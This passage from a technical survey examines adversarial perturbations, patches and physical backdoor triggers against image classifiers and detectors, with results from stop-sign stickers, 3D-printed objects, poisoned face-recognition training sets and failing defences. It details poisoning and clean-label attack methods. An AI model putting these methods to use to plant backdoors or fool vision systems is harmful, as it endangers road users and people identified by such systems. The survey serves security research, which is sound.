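These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target labels for each model and report the highest success rate. The top row is also weak evidence of a flaw, because replacing half of a picture with another one could make a person hesitate too. Tao and colleagues call that result unsurprising.

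The warping result supports the original column. An attacker who controls training can make a model respond to warping, but untampered models mostly lacked this kind of trigger. Write access to the model therefore gives the attacker triggers that a search would not find.

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed triggers that fooled three models at once and tested them on other models trained on the same images. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the models had learned the same superficial patterns. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe similar weaknesses as "natural Trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Their example is a model that always associates cows with grass because the two always appeared together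 in its training pictures. They conclude that attackers could exploit such shortcuts much as they exploit planted triggers.

In this report's terms, a natural backdoor is not a backdoor attack, because nobody has changed the model. An attacker who exploits one is using a patch, a universal perturbation or some other fixed alteration of the image. Tao and colleagues distinguish their findings from universal perturbations, which they say have no specific target and must be imperceptible. Those two criteria distinguish the findings from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations, but not from Brown and colleagues' patch, which is visible and has a chosen target.

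Whether the attacker can choose the trigger is least useful as a distinction when a natural backdoor has an ordinary-looking trigger. Tao and colleagues found that adding the single word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews. A reader would probably not recognise the word as an attack. An attacker who needs only an inconspicuous trigger, and has read access to the model and time to search, may do as well by finding a trigger as by choosing one.

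Searching an unmodified model for a trigger works less well when the attacker has a particular trigger in mind. A backdoor attacker can choose both the trigger and the label, then train the model to connect them. A patch attacker chooses the label but has to accept whatever pattern the search returns. An attacker who exploits a shortcut in the data may not get to choose either, since a model that has learned to associate grass with cows won't take grass as a sign of a speed limit. An attacker who wants black-framed glasses to unlock an administrator's account could search an unmodified face-recognition model for an accessory that helps, but would have no reason to expect the search to return black-framed glasses.

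## Whether perturbations and patches work in front of a camera

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to put the computed pattern in the scene and rely on the camera to capture it. Yuan and colleagues classify this as feasible for adversarial patches but not for perturbations. Experiments since 2016 support each classification only under certain conditions. Some of the disagreement is over terminology, because researchers have called the same stickers both perturbations and patches.

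### What happens between the pattern and the model

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) write the model's output as f(d(x + δ)), where d covers everything that happens to the altered image x + δ before it reaches the model. A printer only approximates the computed colours. How the print looks to the camera depends on the lighting, distance and angle. The lens blurs the image slightly, the sensor adds noise, and software may compress, crop and resize the result.

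Some of these steps undo many more perturbations than others. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) simulated several of the steps separately on 1,000 images, with perturbations that changed pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful perturbations from two of their attacks, and fewer than 20% from a third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those from the more elaborate attacks.

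The linear example suggests why brightness matters so little. Brightening all 100 pixels equally doesn't change the score, because the positive and negative weights cancel out, so the perturbation keeps its full effect. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so if the attacker raised one pixel by 8 and lowered the next by 8, the two changes cancel, but blur leaves a broad blotch of one colour almost unchanged.

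Distance removes fine detail, as blur does. An object three times as far away looks a third as wide, so each pixel averages over an area that nine pixels covered before.

These problems affect a faint perturbation computed for one image the most. Its changes may be smaller than the printer's errors, and they often depend on fine detail. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that an attacker can alter a road sign but not the scenery behind it, which changes as the camera moves. A perturbation spread over the whole picture would have to alter that scenery too. An attacker using a patch can choose strong colours and large shapes, and doesn't need to change the background.

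### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues also tested perturbations with a real camera, using three attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier. The "fast" attack is the single gradient-sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the "basic iterative" attack repeats it in smaller steps. The "least-likely class" attack also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

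Kurakin and colleagues printed the altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, using 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and crop the pictures from it. The table gives what they call the destruction rate, the share of successful perturbations that stopped working once printed and photographed.

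| Attack | Change of up to 16 | Up to 8 | Up to 4 | Up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Least-likely class | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

The most effective attack on image files was the least effective on photos of printed pictures. With changes of up to 16, the least-likely-class attack cut the model's accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on the photos, compared with 71% on photos of unaltered pictures. The crude fast attack cut accuracy to about 36% on both files and photos, compared with 80% on the corresponding clean photos.

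Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test using only images that had fooled the model with at least 80% confidence before printing. With these images, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the strongest fast attack but rose from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. They suggest that iterative methods often reach such high confidence through subtle adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed.

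The fast attack is hard to reconcile with an unqualified "false", particularly since Kurakin and colleagues computed it without allowing for the camera. But they supplied the entire picture, including the background, and photographed it from roughly straight ahead in normal indoor light. An attacker altering a roadside sign has none of these advantages.

### When the camera moves

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested the effect of viewing distance. They computed perturbations to hide stop signs from YOLO, a widely used object detector, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their perturbations were much stronger than those of Kurakin and colleagues, and the one-step attack changed pixel values by up to 51 out of 255.

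With the iterative attack, YOLO detected 29% of the perturbed signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27% of the perturbed signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect at that distance. Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one run it detected a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

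Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues also computed one-step perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier and tested the printed signs on YOLO. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 47% of the perturbed signs and 67% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 7% and 30%. The perturbations computed against the classifier were coarser, which Lu and colleagues think made them easier for the camera to pick up from farther away. They conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance.

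The detector test is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs, which left few detections for an attack to suppress. The attack also tried to suppress everything YOLO might report, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this wasted much of the effort. Above all, they computed the perturbations without considering the camera. They left open whether someone could design a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

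### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this was possible, at least for a classifier. Their method, expectation over transformation, builds the changes in viewing conditions into the search for the pattern. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and τ a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by darkening. The attacker then solves this problem:

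- Maximize the average over τ of log P(y* | τ(x′)) − λ · distance(τ(x′), τ(x)).

The first term rewards confidence in the target label y*. The second penalizes visible changes, with weight λ. The attacker transforms both images before comparing them, so the penalty applies to the changes a camera would capture.

The attacker can't calculate the average over every possible view, so they estimate it by sampling, as Brown and colleagues did when searching for a patch. At each step, the attacker applies a few random transformations to the current x′. One might rotate it by 10 degrees and darken it slightly, while another might enlarge it by 20% and add noise. The attacker traces the gradient for each transformed copy back to the pixels of x′, then uses the average of these gradients to decide how to change the pixels.

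For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, scales from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts in position, and small changes in brightness and noise. They altered 1,000 images, each with a random target label, and tested each one in software under 1,000 new transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time.

For a solid object, the attacker also has to render the object, because the attacker controls its surface colours but the model receives an image of the object. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of pixels from the surface pattern, plus a constant. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient for the surface pattern as easily as for a flat image, and renders the object in new poses during the search.

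Athalye and colleagues had an adversarial turtle and baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photos and a turtle in only 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time.

### Why tolerance needs a stronger pattern

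Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The linear example shows why. Suppose the camera can see the stop sign from two viewpoints, and the clean score is 1.0 from both. The attacker can change 100 pixels, and each change of size ε moves the score by 0.1ε. For 60 of the pixels, the same change lowers the score from both viewpoints, but for the other 40, a change that lowers it from one viewpoint raises it from the other.

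A perturbation of 0.12 computed for the first viewpoint lowers the score there from 1 to −0.2. From the second viewpoint, 60 pixels lower the score by 0.72 in total and 40 raise it by 0.48, so the score drops only from 1 to 0.76 and the model still recognises the sign.

An attacker who wants the perturbation to work from both viewpoints gains nothing overall from the 40 conflicting pixels. Changing the remaining 60 lowers each score by 6ε, so ε must exceed 0.17, compared with 0.10 for a single viewpoint. If the camera also halves every change, as in the earlier example, ε must exceed 0.33. Each added viewpoint probably leaves fewer pixels where the same change lowers every score.

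No perturbation can survive every transformation. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing every pixel with a random value. They also note that the search for a perturbation fails if the attacker limits visible change too tightly. Some of their successful images look identical to the originals, while others are noticeably altered.

The turtle is only a partial answer to Lu and colleagues, because the search covered every rotation but only a narrow range of distances. The farthest simulated camera was 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. Lu and colleagues tripled the distance, and a car approaching a sign covers a much wider range than that.

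### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues designed their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations, for a sign that a car approaches. The attacker solves the following problem:

- Minimize λ‖M · δ‖ + N(δ) + the average of ℓ(F(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ); θ), y*) over many images xᵢ.

M is a mask that is 1 where the attacker may place stickers and 0 elsewhere, so the first term penalizes large changes inside the mask. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each image. Along with artificially altered images, the set includes real photographs from different distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone could miss physical effects.

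N(δ) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours. The product is zero if the colour exactly matches a printable one, and large if it is far from all of them.

Eykholt and colleagues ran the search twice to decide where the stickers should go. The first run could alter the whole sign but favoured changing few pixels, which revealed the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then shaped a mask over those areas to look like graffiti and ran the search again.

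The attacks targeted two small sign classifiers, one trained on US signs and the other on German signs with US stop signs added. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the moving tests, a car with a phone camera drove towards the sign on a straight road at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifiers labelled the stop sign as the speed limit the attacker chose.

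| Pattern | Classifier | Stationary | From a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | US signs | 66.7% | No result given |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photo by hand before classification so that the sign filled the image, as it had during the search. When they cropped at random instead, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The stickers produced a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time on the first and 100% on the second.

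### Perturbations or patches

Eykholt and colleagues call the stickers perturbations in the name of their method, but the stickers are adversarial patches by the definitions given earlier, because they are visible, cover only parts of the sign and have no fixed limit on how far each pixel may change. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), also lists the attack as a patch. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls the stickers "far from subtle" and notes that they are small only in the number of pixels they alter.

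Other experiments fall between the two categories.

| Experiment | What the attacker altered | Limit on the change | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, printed photos | A whole picture | 2 to 16 out of 255 | Perturbation |
| Lu and colleagues, printed stop signs | The whole sign | 51 out of 255 in the one-step attack | Strong perturbation |
| Athalye and colleagues, turtle and baseball | The object's whole surface | A penalty, but no fixed limit | In between |
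| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | The whole sign | A penalty, but no fixed limit | In between |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | Parts of the sign | A penalty, but no fixed limit | Patch |

If the stickers count as perturbations, they refute the "false" in the perturbation row, but if they count as patches, they are some of the best early evidence for the "true" in the patch row and are not evidence about faint perturbations. Calling them patches is more useful to a defender, since a person inspecting a sign might notice a black and white sticker but would probably miss a change of 4 out of 255.

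### From classifiers to detectors

A car's camera captures whole scenes, so a detector has to find the sign first. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' images and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues considered the result too clear to need a significance test and gave no detection rates.

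They offer several explanations. Cropping tightly around a sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers may never have been tested against the variation they were supposed to withstand. A detector places its own box around the sign, usually a little off centre, which shifts the pattern. It also uses the sign's surroundings and works from more detailed images than the 32-by-32-pixel ones that Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers received.

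These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool. However, Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for two classifiers, so the experiment also tested whether the stickers would transfer to other models. An attacker who targets the detector directly could do better.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but needed large perturbations. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that the original sticker attack was too weak to fool detectors and extends it. Some of the new posters and stickers made a detector ignore a real stop sign, and others made it report one that wasn't there.

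*ShapeShifter* (2018), which also targets Faster R-CNN, describes its patterns as "overt". A person would probably notice them but would still recognise the stop sign. Attackers thus fooled detectors by using noticeable patterns instead of faint ones. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that the change must be large enough for the camera to capture, as Yuan and colleagues' "false" also suggests.

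### Lens stickers, projectors and lasers

An attacker can also leave the object unchanged and alter the light that reaches the sensor. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) places a translucent sticker with a computed pattern of dots on the lens. In its main example, the classifier mistakes a keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints and distances.

The dots are too close to the lens for it to focus on them, so they appear as soft spots and the attacker can't use fine detail. The search therefore considers only patterns of blurry dots. However, the pattern stays in the same place in every frame, no matter how far away the object is. The attack is the nearest physical equivalent of a universal perturbation, but the attacker has to touch the camera.

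*SLAP* (2020) uses a projector to shine a computed pattern onto a stop sign so that passing cars fail to detect it. Tests covered two object detectors and two sign classifiers in several light conditions, including outdoors. The projector lets the attacker choose when the error happens, and it leaves nothing on the sign. Training the model on such projections hampered the attack but also reduced the model's accuracy.

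Wei and colleagues list many light-based attacks since 2019. The laser attacks in their survey mostly target lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so they provide little evidence about whether a perturbation works through a camera. Lens stickers and projectors are more relevant, but neither fits easily into Yuan and colleagues' table. Their patterns can be faint or short-lived without being small changes to an image file, and a projected pattern may cover only one object.

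### A faint perturbation that allows for the camera

The best evidence against the "false" for the physical feasibility of perturbations comes from Xu and colleagues, who kept the changes faint and used photographs to refine them. Nobody has an exact formula for the printer or the camera, so an attacker can't compute exact gradients through them. Xu and colleagues instead printed the current version of the picture, photographed it and ran the model on the photo. They then applied the gradient from each pixel of the photo to the corresponding pixel of the image file.

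In their notation, the photo equals x + δ + C, where C is the difference between the photo and the file x + δ. The attacker measures C again at each step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. This approximation is reasonable because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens the same spot in the photo. Attacks based on the gradient's sign only need the direction of each pixel's change to be right, provided that the photo and file are aligned.

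Xu and colleagues tested perturbations on six ImageNet pictures, which they printed on an office laser printer and photographed with a hand-held phone. The model classified five of the six unaltered prints correctly. Perturbations from ordinary projected gradient descent, which changed pixel values by up to 4 out of 255, made the model misclassify all six files, but it still classified three of the six prints correctly. When the search used feedback from the camera under the same limit, the model misclassified all six prints. These perturbations worked less well as files, three of which the model classified correctly, presumably because the search had adapted them to the printer and camera.

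Six pictures are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. As in the test by Kurakin and colleagues, the attacker supplied the whole picture, and markers on the page helped software crop it. The experiment also used 113 printouts. It shows that a camera doesn't always destroy a faint perturbation, but an attacker targeting a moving car would need a pattern that works without a new printout for each view.

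### How well patches hold up

A patch gives the attacker a stronger signal than a perturbation does, but early evidence that patches work in the physical world was limited. Brown and colleagues gave no success rate for their printed toaster patch. Researchers printed eyeglass frames that deceived face recognition, but Eykholt and colleagues note that these tests involved little change in pose, distance or lighting.

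Eykholt and colleagues' sticker tests are stronger evidence because the camera moved, and their tests on household objects show a patch starting to fail with distance. One sticker made a standard classifier label a microwave "phone" in nine of ten photos. Another, meant to make it label a coffee mug "cash machine", worked in all eight photos taken from 20 inches or closer, but in only two of the six taken from farther away. In the other four, the classifier still mislabelled the mug, usually as a pitcher.

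Digital tests can also overstate how well a patch will work in a realistic scene. Xu and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed lighting and materials. They had the simulator render each patch as part of the scene, whereas an existing benchmark pasted patches onto finished images. They used 20 scenes and measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it reports false ones.

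| Patch in the scene | Limit on the change | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | No attack | 43.29% |
| Computed without feedback from the simulator | None | 38.73% |
| Computed with feedback | 2 out of 255 | 33.20% |
| Computed with feedback | 8 out of 255 | 4.22% |
| Computed with feedback | None | 0.00% |

In a simulator test, a garish patch computed without feedback did less damage than a nearly invisible one computed with feedback. How well the attacker accounts for the scene can therefore matter more than how visible the patch is. But the attacker could render hundreds of trial versions in the simulator, while each trial on a real street would require printing and photographing the patch again.

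### One wrong frame and a failed system

Even a patch that reliably causes model errors may not change how a car behaves. A car receives many frames as it approaches a sign, and its software may combine them before deciding whether to brake. Lu and colleagues propose combining them with a rolling majority vote. If a perturbation works only within a short range of distances, correctly classified frames will outnumber misclassified ones.

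Voting can also make a strong attack more reliable. Suppose the software takes a majority vote over five frames and errors in different frames are independent. If each frame has a 30% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time. If that chance is 84.8%, the rate for Eykholt and colleagues' stickers from a moving car, the vote is wrong about 97% of the time. Errors in real frames are not independent, and Lu and colleagues observe that adversarial errors tend to be consistent, so an attack that works at one distance may cause errors in several frames in a row.

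*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks on self-driving cars harder, but that carefully designed examples still deceive the detector.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* questions whether adversarial attacks on road signs matter much. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes less expertise than computing adversarial stickers. Signs also blow over, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so a safe car can't depend on recognising every sign. The argument is convincing for stop signs but less so for face recognition at an airport, where a passenger who covered his face would attract attention. It is also weaker for patterns that add a false object, since a car prepared for a missing sign may still brake for one that doesn't exist.

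Failures of a whole commercial system are the most direct evidence. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes experiments in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. The error affected the car's steering, which Eykholt and colleagues' sign experiments didn't test because their car carried a phone and a driver stayed in control. The Autopilot result doesn't show that Tesla's sign recognition would fail, or that a later version of its lane-keeping system would.

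Wei and colleagues extend the concern to embodied agents, such as robots that act on what their cameras see. For these systems, a patch has to do more than change a label. The robot's movements alter its view of the patch, so the patch must keep working as the robot responds. A single misread frame may have little effect if the robot corrects its movement over the next few frames.

### Two narrower marks

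The entry "false" for perturbations is correct when the attacker computes a faint pattern for one image without allowing for the camera, and the viewing position then changes. It does not hold for every perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues' cruder perturbations still worked after printing, and Xu and colleagues got even faint ones to work in a controlled set-up. A fairer entry would be "sometimes, for a known picture and a steady view".

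The entry "true" for patches is right in that an attacker who knows the model can print a visible pattern that fools it from many positions. The same print may not fool another model or cause a car to drive through the junction. A suitable entry would be "yes, against a known model over a tested range of views".

Much of the remaining difference between perturbations and patches is how visible the attacker is willing to make the pattern. Athalye and colleagues' method can start from a faint perturbation, but as the range of distances and angles grows, the pattern has to get stronger and begins to resemble a patch.

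## Whether backdoor triggers work in front of a camera

A backdoor attacker can keep the trigger as it is and train the model to recognise it from more distances and angles. This is a good reason for Yuan and colleagues to mark backdoors "true" for physical feasibility. How well the trigger works depends on the object, where it appears and which photos the attacker put into the training set.

### From an edited image to a real object

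A yellow Post-it note is still a yellowish square after some blur or a change of colour, and it has no computed details for a camera to lose. Gu and colleagues trained their sign-reading model on photos with squares added by software, and a paper note on a real stop sign still activated the backdoor. That was a single example, though, and is little evidence of how the trigger works at other distances and angles. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, mention one other early attempt, which used eyeglasses and sunglasses as triggers and had mixed results on a small set of images.

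Even a simple trigger fails if it appears outside the positions the model learned. In the linear example, the attacker gave a black corner pixel a weight of −3, so lighting it lowered the stop sign's score from 1.0 to −2.0. If the camera shifts and the bright spot lands on an ordinary pixel with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, the score changes by at most 0.06 and the model still recognises the sign. The attacker can prevent this by training with the spot in several places. If nine normally black pixels get a weight of −3, the spot works on any of them.

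Deep networks tolerate small shifts better than a linear model does, but Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that deep networks can still be very sensitive to them. They planted backdoors in two networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also lowered the rate sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

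Their remedy resembles expectation over transformation, except that the attacker adjusts the model's weights instead of the pattern:

- Minimize the loss on clean images plus the average over τ of ℓ(F(τ(x ⊕ t); θ), y*) on the doctored ones.

Here τ is a random transformation. During training, Li and colleagues randomly mirrored each doctored image, shrank it by up to four pixels and padded the edges to restore its size. The table gives attack success rates for one of the networks, with and without these transformations in training.

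| Trigger | Training | Unchanged image | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | Fixed trigger | 100.0% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Square in the corner | Transformed triggers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint pattern blended into the image | Fixed trigger | 100.0% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint pattern blended into the image | Transformed triggers | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
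| Symmetrical trigger, correct labels | Fixed trigger | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Symmetrical trigger, correct labels | Transformed triggers | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

The recovery is almost complete, but the test images had the same kinds of changes as the training images. A real camera also changes the angle and lighting. Li and colleagues also printed a few doctored images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained on transformed triggers gave the attacker's label for every photo, while the attack failed on the model trained only on a fixed trigger. They don't report how many photos they took.

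### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues ran the first large test of everyday objects as triggers. They used a phone to take 3,205 photos of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors. Of these, 535 showed no trigger and 2,670 showed one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

The attacker in this study can add mislabelled photos to the training set but has no other control over training. Wenger and colleagues took three networks that already recognised faces, replaced each network's last layer and retrained its last two layers on their own photos. A quarter of the training photos showed the trigger and carried the attacker's label. They repeated each attack with each of the 10 volunteers as the target and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

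| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

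Models without a backdoor were 99% to 100% accurate. The paper's summary is slightly too favourable in saying that every object except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time with negligible loss of accuracy. White tape succeeded only 81% of the time on DenseNet, and the dots and tattoos lowered some models' clean accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. A developer who expected 99% accuracy would probably investigate a model that scored 90%. Sunglasses and the bandana were better choices for an attacker on most of these models.

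The earrings failed mainly because of where people wear them rather than their size, since tattoos about as large worked well. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model's output showed that even a model with an earring backdoor relied on the middle of the face. When Wenger and colleagues used software to move the triggers, earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana lowered its rate from 98% to 72%. Retraining only the last two layers may have contributed to the earrings' failure, since the earlier layers had already learned from ordinary faces what to ignore.

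Blur, compression and noise had little effect on the larger triggers. The attack also worked when the attacker controlled only 10 of 75 people's photos and chose a target among the other 65. It still succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses, 98% with the bandana and 99% with the filled-in tattoo, but the rate fell to 85% with the dots and 68% with the tape.

Four defences that worked on digital triggers did poorly on physical ones. Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small triggers, flagged 60% of the models with dot backdoors, 30% of those with tape, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with tattoos or bandanas. Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers in the model's internal responses to its training data. It found about 40% of the poisoned photos, and retraining without them lowered the attack's success by less than two percentage points. Activation Clustering,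 which groups training images by the neurons they activate, missed 35% to 76% of the poisoned photos and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. STRIP, which blends each incoming image with others to see whether a trigger still dominates the model's answer, caught only 11% to 41% of the photos with triggers.

Wenger and colleagues think Activation Clustering failed because real objects resemble things that already appear in clean photos, so they activate many of the same neurons. STRIP has trouble because a bandana, unlike a block of bright pixels, fades when blended with another picture.

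### Doing without staged photographs

Photographing people with a trigger object takes time, so an attacker might paste the object into existing photos instead. When Wenger and colleagues did this with sunglasses and a bandana, the real objects later activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones. Dao, Doan and Wong got a very different result in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, a 2026 conference paper. They compared mislabelled photos of a real object with mislabelled photos that had the object pasted in. The victim retrained the whole network in each case.

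| Real object in the test photo | Training photos with a pasted object | Training photos with the real object |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | 59.5% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | 26.6% | 73.0% |
| Phone | 1.2% | 56.4% |

The amount of poisoned data may explain much of the disagreement. It made up less than 0.3% of the training set in this experiment, whereas Wenger and colleagues tried up to 40%. Dao and colleagues suggest that a network given a few identical pasted objects memorises that exact picture instead of learning what the object looks like in general. The extent of retraining also matters. When the victim retrained only the last layer, pasted sunglasses worked 72.7% of the time.

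An image generator can supply more variety. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. A language model proposes objects that would look natural in the pictures, a generator draws one into each picture with suitable lighting and position, and a third model rejects poor results. In a test, 40 people did no better than chance at telling pictures with a generated dog harness from pictures with a real one.

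To test the backdoors, Wang and colleagues took 100 photos of real scenes for each trigger object, such as a red flower next to a dog. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 59% to 68% of these photos, depending on the object and the network. At 30%, it succeeded on 81% to 100%.

They also printed doctored test images and photographed the prints. At 5% poisoning, the generated flower still worked in 97.6% of these photos, while the fixed pattern from *BadNets* worked in none. A real flower worked in only 65% of photos with the same kind of network. The camera therefore caused little of this drop. Most of it probably came from differences between generated and real flowers, and between the dataset's pictures and the staged scenes.

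Some attackers may need no new pictures. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched the public collections ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear beside many others. To find them, they built a network linking objects that appeared together and looked for the well-connected ones. An attacker can then create a backdoor by changing the labels of pictures in which such an object appears with others. To make jeans a trigger, for example, the attacker gives every picture of a guitar or motorcycle with jeans the same wrong label.

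With 20% of the training data relabelled, three triggers from Open Images produced the attacker's label 68% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. The triggers are real objects photographed in varied settings, so the test is more realistic than pasting a pattern into images. But the attacker can use only the combinations of objects that photographers happened to capture, and a developer could notice a seven-point drop in clean accuracy.

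### Poisoned photos with correct labels

A photo of an employee in sunglasses labelled as the company's chief executive would look wrong to anyone checking the training set. Dao and colleagues avoid this by leaving the employee and the sunglasses out of the training set. The attacker takes ordinary photos of the chief executive, keeps the correct label and changes each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Their most effective version solves this problem:

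- Minimize 1 − cos(g₁, g₂).

Here g₁ and g₂ are gradients with respect to the model's weights. The altered photos of the executive produce g₁ during training, and mislabelled photos of the employee in sunglasses would produce g₂. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, so training on the harmless-looking photos pushes the weights in almost the same direction as training on the mislabelled ones would.

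With 26 to 30 altered photos, less than 0.3% of the training set, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with sunglasses and 100% with a fake beard. In a harder test on animal pictures, it made a model label a cat with a tennis ball as a koala 75.3% of the time and a cat with a phone as a red panda 61.5% of the time. Mislabelled photos of the real objects did no better in the animal test.

These rates call for some caution because Dao and colleagues used half of the employee's trigger photos to design the poison and then measured success on all of them. They also assumed that the attacker knew the victim's architecture. Poison computed for one network worked at most 0.4% of the time on three others. Computing the poison on four architectures together raised the rates to between 37% and 94%, but the victim's architecture was one of the four.

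*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, shows how much an attack's success depends on which people are the source and target. It used 21,238 photos of 10 volunteers and seven accessories. With the maximum pixel change halved to 8 out of 255, a sticker never worked for one source-target pair but worked 65.1% of the time for another. A face mask worked 93.7% and 58.5% of the time for the same two pairs. Earrings again did badly, at 10.8% and 1.6%. An attacker who wants to leave the labels unchanged therefore can't assume that any object will work as a trigger.

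### Detectors and robots

Relying on a fixed position is an even greater weakness when the target is an object detector, which has to find the trigger anywhere in a scene. Liu and colleagues trained detection transformers on 640-by-640-pixel images with a small pattern in the top left corner. When they moved the pattern across the image, the attack's average success rate was only about 4%. Within 80 pixels of the corner, the average was 51.3% for a 50-pixel pattern and 12.8% for a 10-pixel pattern. Liu and colleagues therefore photographed a mug from several angles and inserted the photos into the training images at different sizes and positions.

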